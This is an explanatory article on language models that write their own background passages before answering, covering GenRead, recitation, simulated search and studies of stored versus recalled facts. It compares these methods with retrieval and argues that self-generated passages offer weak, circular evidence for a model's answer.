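# Using a language model as its own knowledge source: self-generated evidence and circular verification

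## What does it mean for a language model to be its own source?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Many people now use chatbots built on such models as an alternative to search, according to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A chatbot can answer a factual question by looking up documents or by using what it learned in training. The model can also first write an encyclopedia-style background passage about the question, then answer from that passage. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, named this method generate-then-read, or GenRead, and found that it often gives better answers than asking the model directly.

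The passage has no support beyond the model that wrote it. How much that matters depends on what the passage is for. The GenRead paper includes the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" A passage might help a model arrive at the answer "Olympia", and it might also give somebody else a reason to accept that answer. A passage that helps the model answer correctly can still be a poor reason for anyone else to believe the answer.

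### Basic terms

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone, without consulting a document. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They come to hold facts as a side effect of learning to predict text, as the Anthropic tutorial explains. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of whether this knowledge could replace a database. They gave models sentences with a gap, such as one that states the year of Dante's birth but leaves the place blank, and checked which words the models ranked highest. On open-domain questions, their best model had the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system with supervised training for the task. They also saw it as an advantage that a model needs no hand-built schema or human labelling.

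Retrieval means fetching existing documents from a corpus or the web and placing them in the model's input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a text generator to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An engineer can replace such an index when the world changes, and anyone can read the passages retrieved from it. The model's weights are much harder to update or inspect. Google DeepMind (2025) uses separate benchmarks for a model's internal knowledge and its use of search.

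Context is the text available to a model when it answers, whoever wrote it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* counts the model's own response as part of this text, so a paragraph the model just wrote and a web page it fetched are both context. A model can have a document in context without drawing its answer from it. According to Augenstein's *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. On one benchmark, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer.

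The reader is the model that answers the question from the passages it is given. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), Danqi Chen and colleagues used a Document Retriever to find articles and a Document Reader to extract the answer.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a widely used chatbot that gave three different answers, all wrong, when asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation.

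Exact match, the usual score in this field, is the share of answers that equal an accepted answer after normalising spelling and punctuation. For the Zeus question, the accepted answers are "Olympia" and "Elis". The score is easy to compute but sometimes unfair. GenRead was marked wrong for naming the actor Geoffrey Palmer because the answer key had only "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". Exact match also measures only the answer, not the passage that led to it.

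### The argument for replacing search

Besides the GenRead paper, two later ones rely on much the same case for doing without a search engine: Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, and Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers trained the model on text from across the web.
2. The model's weights hold much of what that text contained.
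3. The model can write a passage fitted to the question.
4. Writing a passage requires no document index and incurs no search fees.
5. So a passage from the model can take the place of a retrieved one.

All four premises are empirical, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Nobody disputes that large models learn from web-scale text, but it is harder to establish whether a particular page was in a leading model's training data, because outsiders usually have no access to that data.

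*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests fairly directly how much knowledge a model's weights hold. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each one, they showed a model the article up to just before the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts this way. The researchers then removed the article and asked ordinary questions in two wordings and in both directions (for example, where a band played its first gig, and which band played its first gig there). A model had to get all four versions right more often than not. The same models failed on 25–33% of the facts when they could not reason before answering.

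The model contains most of the content, but a plain question does not always retrieve it. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers probably prioritise it in training. An organisation's internal documents may never have been in the training data, in which case prompting cannot recover them.

The premise about fitted passages is the easiest to accept, but it is also easy to overinterpret. Yu and colleagues told the model to "generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question". A good language model will produce text with the right topic, tone and length, but a false passage can fit the request in these ways too.

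The saving depends on what one counts. Training a model to search can take hundreds of thousands of search requests, Sun and colleagues note, and commercial search providers charge for them. For ordinary question answering, Yu and colleagues worked out the computation instead. Encoding all 21 million Wikipedia chunks for their retriever takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, once. After that each question costs about 3.2 × 10¹⁰. Writing ten passages with a model of 175 billion parameters costs about 9.6 × 10¹³ operations per question, which is some three thousand times as much. With X questions, the two methods cost the same when

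9.6 × 10¹³ · X = 2.3 × 10¹⁷ + 3.2 × 10¹⁰ · X

which gives an X of about 2,400 (the paper has 2,473). Below that number, writing is cheaper; a busy service would pass it quickly. Operations are only a rough guide to money, as the paper itself warns, and the figures are for a model from 2022. Still, "no index and no fees" doesn't mean cheap.

Even if all four premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "take the place of" means. If it means helping a reader reach accepted answers, experiments can settle the question. If it means giving a person grounds to believe the answer, the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the premises concerns whether the passage is true or whether anyone could find out. This stronger conclusion needs the further premise that a text the model wrote to suit the question supports the answer as well as a text somebody else wrote for another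 purpose. That premise is doubtful, and higher exact-match scores wouldn't establish it.

### Who writes, who reads and who checks

"The model is its own source" can describe three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Writer | Reader | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model writes and reads the passage | The answering model | The same model | None before the answer goes out |
| A second model plays the search engine | A model that simulates search results | A model in training | Software compares the final answer with a known one; nothing tests the passage |
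| Published output returns as a document | Some model, at an earlier date | Any model or person that finds the page | Whatever the publisher did, if anything |

When one model both writes and reads the evidence, it can do so in two separate steps, as in the basic form of GenRead, or in a single output. In self-search, which Fan and colleagues study, that output contains the model's search query, the "search results" it wrote without running a search, and its answer.

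In ZeroSearch, a second model simulates a search engine, but it doesn't offer a second opinion and isn't meant to. Its prompt contains the question, the correct answer, and a word that sets whether the documents should be "useful" or "noisy". If the correct answer is Olympia, the simulator can copy that name from the prompt into a document. A model that is learning to search practices on these documents, and Sun and colleagues switch to real Google results for the final test. The two models can also be closely related, since the default simulator and several of the models it trains are versions of Qwen 2.5.

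Published output is the hardest of the three to recognise. If someone had pasted GenRead's passage about Zeus into a page on a travel site in 2022, a search tool could return that page today. The retrieval system would have worked as designed, and the reader would have a real document with a web address and a date earlier than the question, even though the claim about Zeus came from a model's weights.

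### What a passage must do to count as evidence

A reader should be able to trace a passage used as evidence to a source that exists apart from the answer, such as an article with a revision history and references of its own. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) lists this among the benefits of retrieval, because the system can show its supporting documents and a user can check the answer against them. Lewis and colleagues apply the same idea when they define factuality as whether trusted external sources can corroborate a statement.

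The passage should also be likely to have read differently had the claim been false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(passage | claim true) / P(passage | claim false)

If a model's passage would agree with its answer almost as often when the answer is wrong as when it is right, the passage should barely change a doubter's mind, however well it reads. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions of some type, so the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. If the passages it writes agree with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, agreement raises the odds only to about 4.2 to 1. Agreement from outside documents that match only 70% of the right answers but just 5% of the wrong ones is much stronger evidence, and raises the odds to 56 to 1.

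The outside document in this example is independent evidence because its errors are unrelated to the errors of the claim it tests. Checking a claim against a source that depends on the same model or the same error is circular verification.

Suppose someone doubts that the answer to the Zeus question is Olympia. The retriever's top passage comes from the Wikipedia article "Ancient Greek religion". Most of it is about festivals, but it describes the Olympic Games as "a religious festival, held at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia". Yu and colleagues comment that the answer is hard to infer from this, and they are right. The passage doesn't mention a patron god or a city, and the word "sanctuary" might even make the doubter wonder whether Olympia was a city at all. The doubter does get an article to open, and decent evidence for a smaller claim, that Zeus had a sanctuary at Olympia. Whoever wrote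 the sentence was describing Greek festivals and had no stake in this question, so they would probably have named a different place if the sanctuary had been there.

The generated passage begins "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia". It then places the city in the north-western Peloponnese and mentions the Games held there every four years in Zeus's honour. This is much easier to read because the opening turns the question into a statement and fills in the answer. The prompt asked for a document from Wikipedia, but a reader who doubts the passage has no article to check it against.

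A passage written by a language model supports a claim only if the model would have been less likely to write it had the claim been false. For someone who has not yet consulted the model, the passage is worth about as much as the model's track record on such questions, which may be a good deal. It is worth much less to someone who already has the model's answer and wants to check it. If training left a mistaken link between Zeus and the city of Olympia, the same mistake would produce both the answer and the passage. The passage would then be about as likely whether the answer was true or false, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be near 1 and the passage should barely change the reader's confidence in the answer.

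Asking a model again helps less than one might hope. In ten passages from a variant of GenRead that uses varied examples in its prompts, the name Olympia appeared nine times, against once in the top ten retrieved passages, but all ten generated passages came from one model. Steady agreement suggests that the weights hold a stable association, because a model with nothing stored about a subject may give scattered answers, like the three dissertation titles. It is much weaker evidence that the association is correct. One of the generated passages calls Olympia a city in its first sentence and a sanctuary in Elis in its second, which could lead a careful skeptic to the same worry that the retrieved passage raised. Exact match still counts "Olympia" as correct, whichever passage the reader had.

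## How does writing a passage before answering compare with looking one up?

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) found that a model answered worse with a generated passage than with a retrieved one, and no better than with no passage at all. The researchers gave BERT text to read with each question in a fill-in-the-gap test that Petroni's group had built a year earlier. BERT predicts missing words and isn't built to write paragraphs, so the generated passages came from a separate model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on news articles. The researchers gave that model a question such as "Where was X born?" and kept the next five sentences it produced.

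| Text given to BERT with the question | Right word ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.5% |
| A passage about a different subject | 30.0% |
| A generated passage | 29.0% |
| The top paragraph from a Wikipedia retriever | 42.8% |
| A Wikipedia snippet known to concern the subject | 63.6% |

Petroni and colleagues don't list the drop from 30.5% to 29.0% among their statistically significant differences, so it is safer to read it as "no help on average" than as "harm". Many individual answers still changed. On the largest part of the test, about 34,000 facts, generated passages improved BERT's answer on 7.0% of questions and worsened it on 8.2%. Retrieved paragraphs improved it on 17.2% and worsened it on 6.3%. In about three-quarters of the cases where a generated passage worsened the answer, the passage didn't contain the correct answer.

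BERT was partly protected against bad passages because its training had included a second task, predicting whether one stretch of text follows on from another. It classified passages about the wrong subject as following on from the question only 10–14% of the time, and such passages barely affected its answers. It classified 95–97% of the generated passages as following on, a higher rate than for the retrieved ones. One question asked what field the astronomer Allan Sandage worked in. The generated passage included questions about how many hours a week he worked and whether he got paid, along with a statement that he did not have a car. BERT rated this a near-certain continuation and answered "finance". The rating measured whether a passage sounded like it belonged with the question, and text written in response to the question nearly always did, whether or not it was right.

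### GenRead, step by step

GenRead came two years later and used a far larger writer. Yu and colleagues took InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and in the basic version had it both write the passage and read it. They describe the method with a formula:

p(a|q) = Σᵢ p(a|dᵢ, q) · p(dᵢ|q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer, and each dᵢ is a passage the model might write. The probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities given each passage, weighted by how likely the model is to write that passage.

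Nobody can add up every passage a model might write, so GenRead keeps a single one, d̂, and treats it as if it were the only possibility:

p(a|q) ≈ p(a|d̂, q)

Ideally, d̂ would be the most probable passage. In the experiments, d̂ came from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next piece of text at each step but may not produce the most likely passage overall.

Using only the likeliest passage, instead of summing over all possible passages, can change the answer. Suppose that, for the question about Zeus's city, a model would write one passage naming Athens with probability 0.4 and two differently worded passages naming Olympia with probability 0.3 each. Suppose also that it always answers with the city in the passage. The likeliest passage gives Athens, but the full sum favours Olympia by 0.6 to 0.4.

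The method calls the model twice. The first call asks it to write a background passage. The second gives it the passage and the question, and tells it to refer to the passage and reply with just one entity. Nothing else carries over from the first call. Yu and colleagues tried three wordings of the second prompt and averaged the scores.

### Results without training

The main tests used three sets of questions. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches whose answers human annotators found in Wikipedia. TriviaQA comes from trivia and quiz-league websites. WebQuestions (WebQ) comes from Google's search suggestions, and its answers are entries in the Freebase database. The table gives exact-match scores for InstructGPT with no training on any of the three sets.

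| What InstructGPT read | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Its own passage | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| A Google result | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| A passage from DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| A passage from BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |

BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question. DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) compares numerical representations of questions and passages, and its developers trained it on these same datasets.

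Writing a passage first improved scores on all three datasets. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 6.9 points over the question alone, but the gains in their table (7.1, 1.5 and 6.0) average 4.9. Written passages scored about the same as Google results overall, with a clear lead only on WebQ, where they won with all three wordings of the second prompt. On TriviaQA, Google led by 60.3 to 58.5 with one wording and trailed by 57.5 to 59.3 with another.

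The retrieval baseline in this comparison was also fairly weak. The reader got only one retrieved document, and on TriviaQA, InstructGPT did worse with a passage from DPR or BM25 than with no passage. Beating retrieval on that dataset therefore partly means beating an unhelpful passage. A modern search agent would be a stronger baseline because it can search again when the first page doesn't help.

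Results on fact-checking were similar. On FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, InstructGPT scored 77.6% alone, 80.4% with a passage it wrote itself and 82.9% with Google. On a harder set, in which players of a game wrote the claims to fool each other, writing a passage first raised its score from 59.4% to 65.5%, about the same as the 66.0% it scored with Google.

### Getting ten different passages

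A retriever can return ten passages as easily as one, and they come from different places. A language model asked ten times tends to repeat itself, even when the software picks its words partly at random. Yu and colleagues therefore developed a way to push it towards variety:

1. Collect one passage for every question in the training set, either by having the model write it or by retrieving it with BM25.
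2. Use GPT-3 to turn each pair of question and passage into a list of 12,288 numbers, and sort the pairs into K groups with similar numbers (K-means clustering).
3. For a new question, pick five pairs from one group, show them to the model as examples, and have it write a passage. Do this once for each group, which gives K passages.

The examples steer the model differently each time. Ten passages made this way improved final answers by 2.2 points on average over ten made by random sampling. Picking the five examples from the whole training set instead of from clusters lowered the scores by about one point, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from showing the model examples.

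They also asked 30 computer science students to write prompts, and scored each prompt by how often the resulting passages contained the answer. GenRead's standard prompt, which begins with "Generate", scored 66.0. A nearly identical one that began with "Retrieve" scored 60.5, although the model can't retrieve anything with either prompt.

### Results with a trained reader

In the stronger version of GenRead, InstructGPT still wrote the passages, but a smaller model read them. The smaller model, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), can take in many passages at once, and the researchers trained it on each dataset.

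| Passages | Reader parameters | TriviaQA | WebQ | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from Wikipedia | 770 million | 67.6 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| 10 from Wikipedia | 3 billion | 66.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| 10 from Google | 3 billion | 70.1 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| 10 written, random sampling | 3 billion | 69.6 | 52.6 | 42.6 |
| 10 written, clustering | 3 billion | 71.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |

The paper's headline scores of 71.6 and 54.4 beat the best baseline that retrieved from Wikipedia by about four points each. On Natural Questions, the same system lost to that baseline by almost six points. Averaged over the three datasets, its lead was only 0.6 points (57.1 to 56.5).

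The writer's size mattered a great deal. Yu and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA and WebQ tests with smaller versions of InstructGPT, from 150 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and only the 175-billion-parameter version beat retrieval. The 2020 trial may have failed partly because its writer had 1.4 billion parameters, though the readers and tests were also different.

A mismatch in dates explains at least some of the loss on Natural Questions. The answer key comes from Wikipedia as it stood in 2018, and the DPR baseline searches a copy from December 2018, but InstructGPT's training data ran later. When asked who has the most followers on Instagram, GenRead and Google both answered Cristiano Ronaldo, which was correct by then but scored zero because the key lists Selena Gomez. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16.5% of the questions have answers that change with time, and another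 group's finding that a retriever scores 4.4 points lower when it searches the 2021 Wikipedia instead of the 2018 one. Google's low score of 45.0 fits this account, because Google also returns recent pages.

The researchers then checked 100 of GenRead's answers on this dataset by hand. Of these, 49 matched the answer key. They attributed 29 of the other 51 to problems with the question or the key, because 13 questions had answers that depended on the date and 16 had an incomplete list of accepted answers. The remaining 22 were real errors, and in 12 of them none of the passages contained the answer. This count calls for a little caution because nobody checked the retrieval system's errors in the same way, and an incomplete key also lowers that system's score, though probably by less.

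Written passages also contained fewer of the accepted answers on Natural Questions, where many questions have more than one. Ten written passages together contained 61.7% of them, compared with 67.9% for ten passages retrieved by DPR. On WebQ, the written passages did better, with 62.1% against 58.8%. The outdated answer key may also explain some of the gap on Natural Questions, but repetition among the written passages is a likely cause too.

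Giving the trained reader both retrieved and written passages raised its average score by 5.7 points over DPR passages alone and 4.4 points over written ones alone. The score also rose in a separate test that replaced ten retrieved passages with ten written ones, keeping the total the same, so the gain did not come only from having more text. Presumably each source supplies answers that the other misses, and later work has looked for better ways to combine them.

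### What "contains the answer" means

Yu and colleagues report that a single written passage contains the correct answer more often than the top passage retrieved by DPR on all three datasets. They measure this with recall@K, the share of questions for which at least one of the first K passages contains an accepted answer. For one passage, recall is 69.6% for writing and 53.2% for DPR on TriviaQA, and 48.0% and 44.6% on Natural Questions. With ten passages, DPR is ahead on Natural Questions, 74.5% to 70.9%, because additional written passages add less new information.

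Software computes this score by searching the passage for the answer as a string of characters. It doesn't test whether the passage is true, or even whether the passage gives that string as the answer. One question in the paper asks for the collection of districts to the east of the Jordan River, and the accepted answers are "Jordan" and "Golan Heights". One generated passage wrongly calls these districts the West Bank, which is on the other side of the river, but it counts as a hit because it mentions that the West Bank borders Jordan. Any passage that repeats the question's words also counts as a hit, because "Jordan" is in "Jordan River". All ten generated passages and eight of the ten retrieved ones were hits.

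The flaw inflates both columns, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the retriever's recall may come from irrelevant passages. But a Wikipedia paragraph about water politics that happens to mention Jordan may well be accurate, even though it is useless for this question, whereas the generated passage answers the question directly and gets it wrong. If the reader replied "the West Bank", exact match on the final answer would mark it as incorrect. Recall still counts the passage as a hit, so a high recall score is no evidence that a model writes true passages.

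### Reciting instead of composing

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022), published the same year as GenRead, describes a closely related method. Recitation prompts the model to reproduce a passage it read in training, whereas GenRead prompts it to compose a document that suits the question. The researchers compare recitation to a student in a closed-book exam being asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read a sentence stating that digit, but may be able to recite "3.1415926535" and count to it.

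The prompt gives a few examples, each with a question, a line stating that the answer can be found in the following Wikipedia page, section and paragraph, and a passage. For Natural Questions, the passages are real Wikipedia extracts, and for the other datasets, the researchers wrote them from web searches. The model continues the pattern for a new question. A second prompt puts the recited passage before the question and asks for the answer.

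Sun, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 recitations for each question, had the model answer from each one, and took the most common answer. This estimates the sum that GenRead reduces to one term, because passages the model is more likely to write appear more often in the sample and so count for more. In the made-up Zeus example, the most common answer from 20 samples would probably be Olympia.

On Natural Questions, with five examples in the prompt, recitation improved all four models that the researchers tested:

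| Model | Direct answer | Recitation, 20 votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| Codex | 31.5 | 35.8 |

These gains are hard to interpret because the direct method got one attempt, while recitation got 20 and chose the final answer by vote. The scores rose with the number of recitations, so some of the improvement may be due to voting. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, offers a fairer test because chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, also got 20 votes. PaLM scored 20.5 directly, 23.7 with chain of thought and 26.5 with recitation. Recitation's lead over chain of thought was about one point for UL2 and OPT.

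In one refinement, the model first writes the address of a Wikipedia paragraph, which consists of the page title, section headings and paragraph number. Most paragraphs have a unique address. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM to generate these addresses and the matching paragraphs. They then sampled a varied set of addresses, removed duplicates, and generated each paragraph greedily to keep it as accurate as possible. This raised PaLM's score on Natural Questions from 28.7 to 32.2. The address looks like a citation, and a person could look it up, but the system generates the paragraph without opening the page.

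"Recitation" describes what the prompt asks for, but the model may not be repeating something it read. Asked whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States, UL2 generated four recitations. They placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago, and For Against in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Nashville and New York City. At most one home town per band can be right, but all four recitations support the answer "yes", so a vote among them would be unanimous.

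The comparison with retrieval also depended on the model. On 1,024 Natural Questions examples, UL2 scored 14.2 with recitation and 16.3 with the top BM25 passage, while Codex, a stronger model, scored 35.8 with recitation and 33.2 with the BM25 passage. Both did far better with the passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer, with UL2 scoring 41.0 and Codex 49.3. The best possible retrieval would therefore have easily beaten recitation, and Codex's recitation outperformed only a simple retriever limited to one passage.

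A model's correct answer doesn't always appear in the passage it wrote beforehand. In the error analysis, 33.6% of UL2's individual attempts at TriviaQA questions had the right answer in both the recitation and the reply, and another 12.1% had the right reply after a recitation that didn't contain it. More than a quarter of UL2's correct replies therefore followed a passage that did not state the answer, and the share was slightly higher for OPT. String matching will have missed a few paraphrases, but reading those passages would still often fail to show why the model answered as it did.

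### Which results have newer tests?

Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the 2022 experiment in *From Retrieval to Generation*. They gave six small open models (2 to 13 billion parameters) passages generated with GenRead, retrieved passages, or both, on the same three datasets. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reader, generated passages scored 21.5 on Natural Questions and 48.7 on TriviaQA, compared with 23.2 and 43.6 for passages retrieved by DPR and 12.8 and 40.1 for those retrieved by BM25. As in 2022, good retrieval did better on Natural Questions and generated passages did better on TriviaQA.

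Some of the other figures look doubtful. For three of the six reader models, the retrieval-only scores on Natural Questions are almost identical whichever retriever supplied the passages, even though DPR's top passage contains the answer more than twice as often as BM25's in the same paper. That difference should normally affect the scores, so those rows are weak evidence. The reader models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, though the paper is more recent.

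A test from October 2026 uses somewhat newer models but doesn't include retrieval. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) took questions that come with a background passage, such as a patient's history, and inserted a one-sentence explanation that the model had written without seeing the question or the answer options. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, this raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.7 points for five of seven open models and lowered it for the other two, both Llama models.

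The researchers then tested whether the gains were real improvements. A method that randomly changes a model's answers will fix some and break others, and the score will rise if the model has more narrow misses than narrow hits. For comparison, they kept the size of each change but flipped its direction at random, repeating this 1,000 times. Gains of about 2.4 points for Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and Olmo 3, and 2.5 for a larger Gemma 3, failed the test. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, passed with a gain of 0.3. This is a bigger concern for multiple-choice tests than for GenRead, because a random change on an open question will seldom produce the accepted answer. It is still a good reason to report how many answers a passage fixed and how many it broke, as the BERT trial did.

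For current models, the closest equivalent to writing a passage first is reasoning before answering. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested this with no documents available. Letting GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reason first raised its TriviaQA score from 45.2% to 60.1% and its Natural Questions score from 24.6% to 30.7%. Olmo 3 gained by similar amounts. A much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model gained less than one point on either test. Small models also failed as passage writers in GenRead. The scoring is looser than exact match, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

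GenRead compared InstructGPT answering alone, from its own passage and from search results. None of these three papers makes that comparison with a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and the size of the 2022 gains probably wouldn't carry over to one. In Ma and Hewitt's test, GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on TriviaQA with reasoning switched on and no documents, so any passage could add at most 9.2 points. It scored 57.0% on Natural Questions, which leaves more room for improvement, although some of its answers will have been marked wrong because the answer key is out of date.

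## Why can a passage that adds no new information improve the answer?

When InstructGPT wrote a passage before answering, its score on Natural Questions rose from 20.9 to 28.0, although it consulted nothing in between. Everything in the passage came from the question, the model's weights and, if the software picks words partly at random, chance. Call the question Q, the weights W, the random numbers R, the passage D and the correct answer A. Then

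D = f(Q, W, R)

and, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the correct answer,

P(A | Q, W, D) = P(A | Q, W)

Someone who knew the question and the model's weights, and could work out everything that follows from them, would learn nothing about the answer from the passage, so it can't have added outside evidence. The passage may still be right by luck, if random sampling happens to produce Olympia rather than Athens, but a reader couldn't tell that from the text.

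The equation rules out less than it seems to, because no real reader can work out everything that follows from billions of weights, and neither can the model when it has to answer immediately.

The equation also holds only when the writer and the reader are the same model. In the stronger version of GenRead, the writer was much larger than the reader, so its passages could help by supplying facts that the reader's weights lacked.

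Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure what a limited reader gains. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message holds as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. Decryption can't add any, and nor can any other operation on the data (the data processing inequality). Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a set V of prediction methods that the actual reader can run. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

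I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the smallest average prediction error that any method in V can reach, first without X and then with it. If V contains every possible method, the difference between the two errors is the ordinary measure of information, and processing can't raise it. If V contains only methods for reading plain language, the encrypted message gives them almost no usable information, while the decrypted one may give them a great deal.

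A hard question for a language model is a bit like the encrypted message. Here V is what the model can compute when it answers directly. The model might answer "Athens" from the question alone but "Olympia" when it also has a passage, even though the passage follows from the question and the weights. The theory shows only that a passage can improve the answer in this way. This happens only if models hold knowledge that a plain question doesn't bring out.

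### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues measured the amount of this knowledge by testing the model on each fact with and without the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. For example, one text says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. Without the text, the model answers two questions about who the bassist was and two reverse questions about which band Paterson formed with the other three.

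The researchers sampled eight responses to every question q and computed

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on either test with the text (completing the sentence or answering a question). It counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions without the text. The 13 models, from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, gave about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and in a check, GPT-5 agreed with its grades 98.2% of the time.

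The frontier models stored 95–98% of facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning (26–34% in the paper's results section). The scoring rules widen this gap, because one pass out of two is much easier than four out of four. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72% of the time. But the rules don't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for only 82.9% of its stored facts, and both reversed questions for 74%.

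One weakness of the storage test is that a hundred words of Wikipedia might help a model guess the answer. The researchers tried to select facts that can't be guessed and switched reasoning off for this test, which should limit the problem. The model also didn't write the text, so a pass shows that the right words can lead a model to an answer they don't contain, but not that the model could have written those words itself.

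Rare facts turn out to be mostly a recall problem. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a difference of five points. The difference in recall was about four times as large, and reasoning before answering reduced it:

| Stored facts that the model recalled | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
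| Gemini 3 Pro, most-visited pages | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-visited pages | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, forward questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | about 93% |

Reversed questions are harder only when the model has to produce the answer. When the models chose from four options instead, nine of the 13 did better on reversed questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The link between Paterson and the band therefore seems to be in the weights in both directions. However, the options include the answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

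In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning worked mainly by deduction or educated guessing, it should have recovered more of the facts they had not stored. Even with reasoning, the frontier models could not recall about 11–12% of all facts.

Larger models can still fail to recall facts they have stored. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, but failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

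The effect of reasoning also depends on whether a model was trained to reason or only prompted to. Models trained to reason became more consistent, giving the right answer on a larger share of their eight attempts. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly on nearly every attempt. GPT-4.1, prompted in the same way, improved modestly on both measures. GenRead also relies on a prompt, so the 40–65% recovery rate may not apply to it. The researchers warn that these models differ in more than their training for reasoning.

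Ma and Hewitt found that even models trained to reason don't recall facts as well as they could. Adding a cue to think step by step improved their factual recall but not their mathematics. Training a model on TriviaQA, with a reward for correct answers, raised its score by 9.9% on TriviaQA and 4.2% on Natural Questions. The gain was 0.6% on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions.

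### What the extra text does

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Calderon's, looked for the mechanism in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". Nearly all of these questions ask for a single fact and require no deduction.

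When models had up to 100 attempts at each question, reasoning raised the share of questions they answered correctly at least once. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled that share at some numbers of attempts. So reasoning also produced correct answers that the model was otherwise unlikely to give. It helped no more on the roughly 100 questions labelled complex than on the simple ones, though the comparison is imprecise because there were so few complex questions.

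In the next experiments, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The filler contains no facts, so new information can't explain the gain. Each extra piece of text gives the network another position at which to compute, and the answer can draw on the results from all of them.

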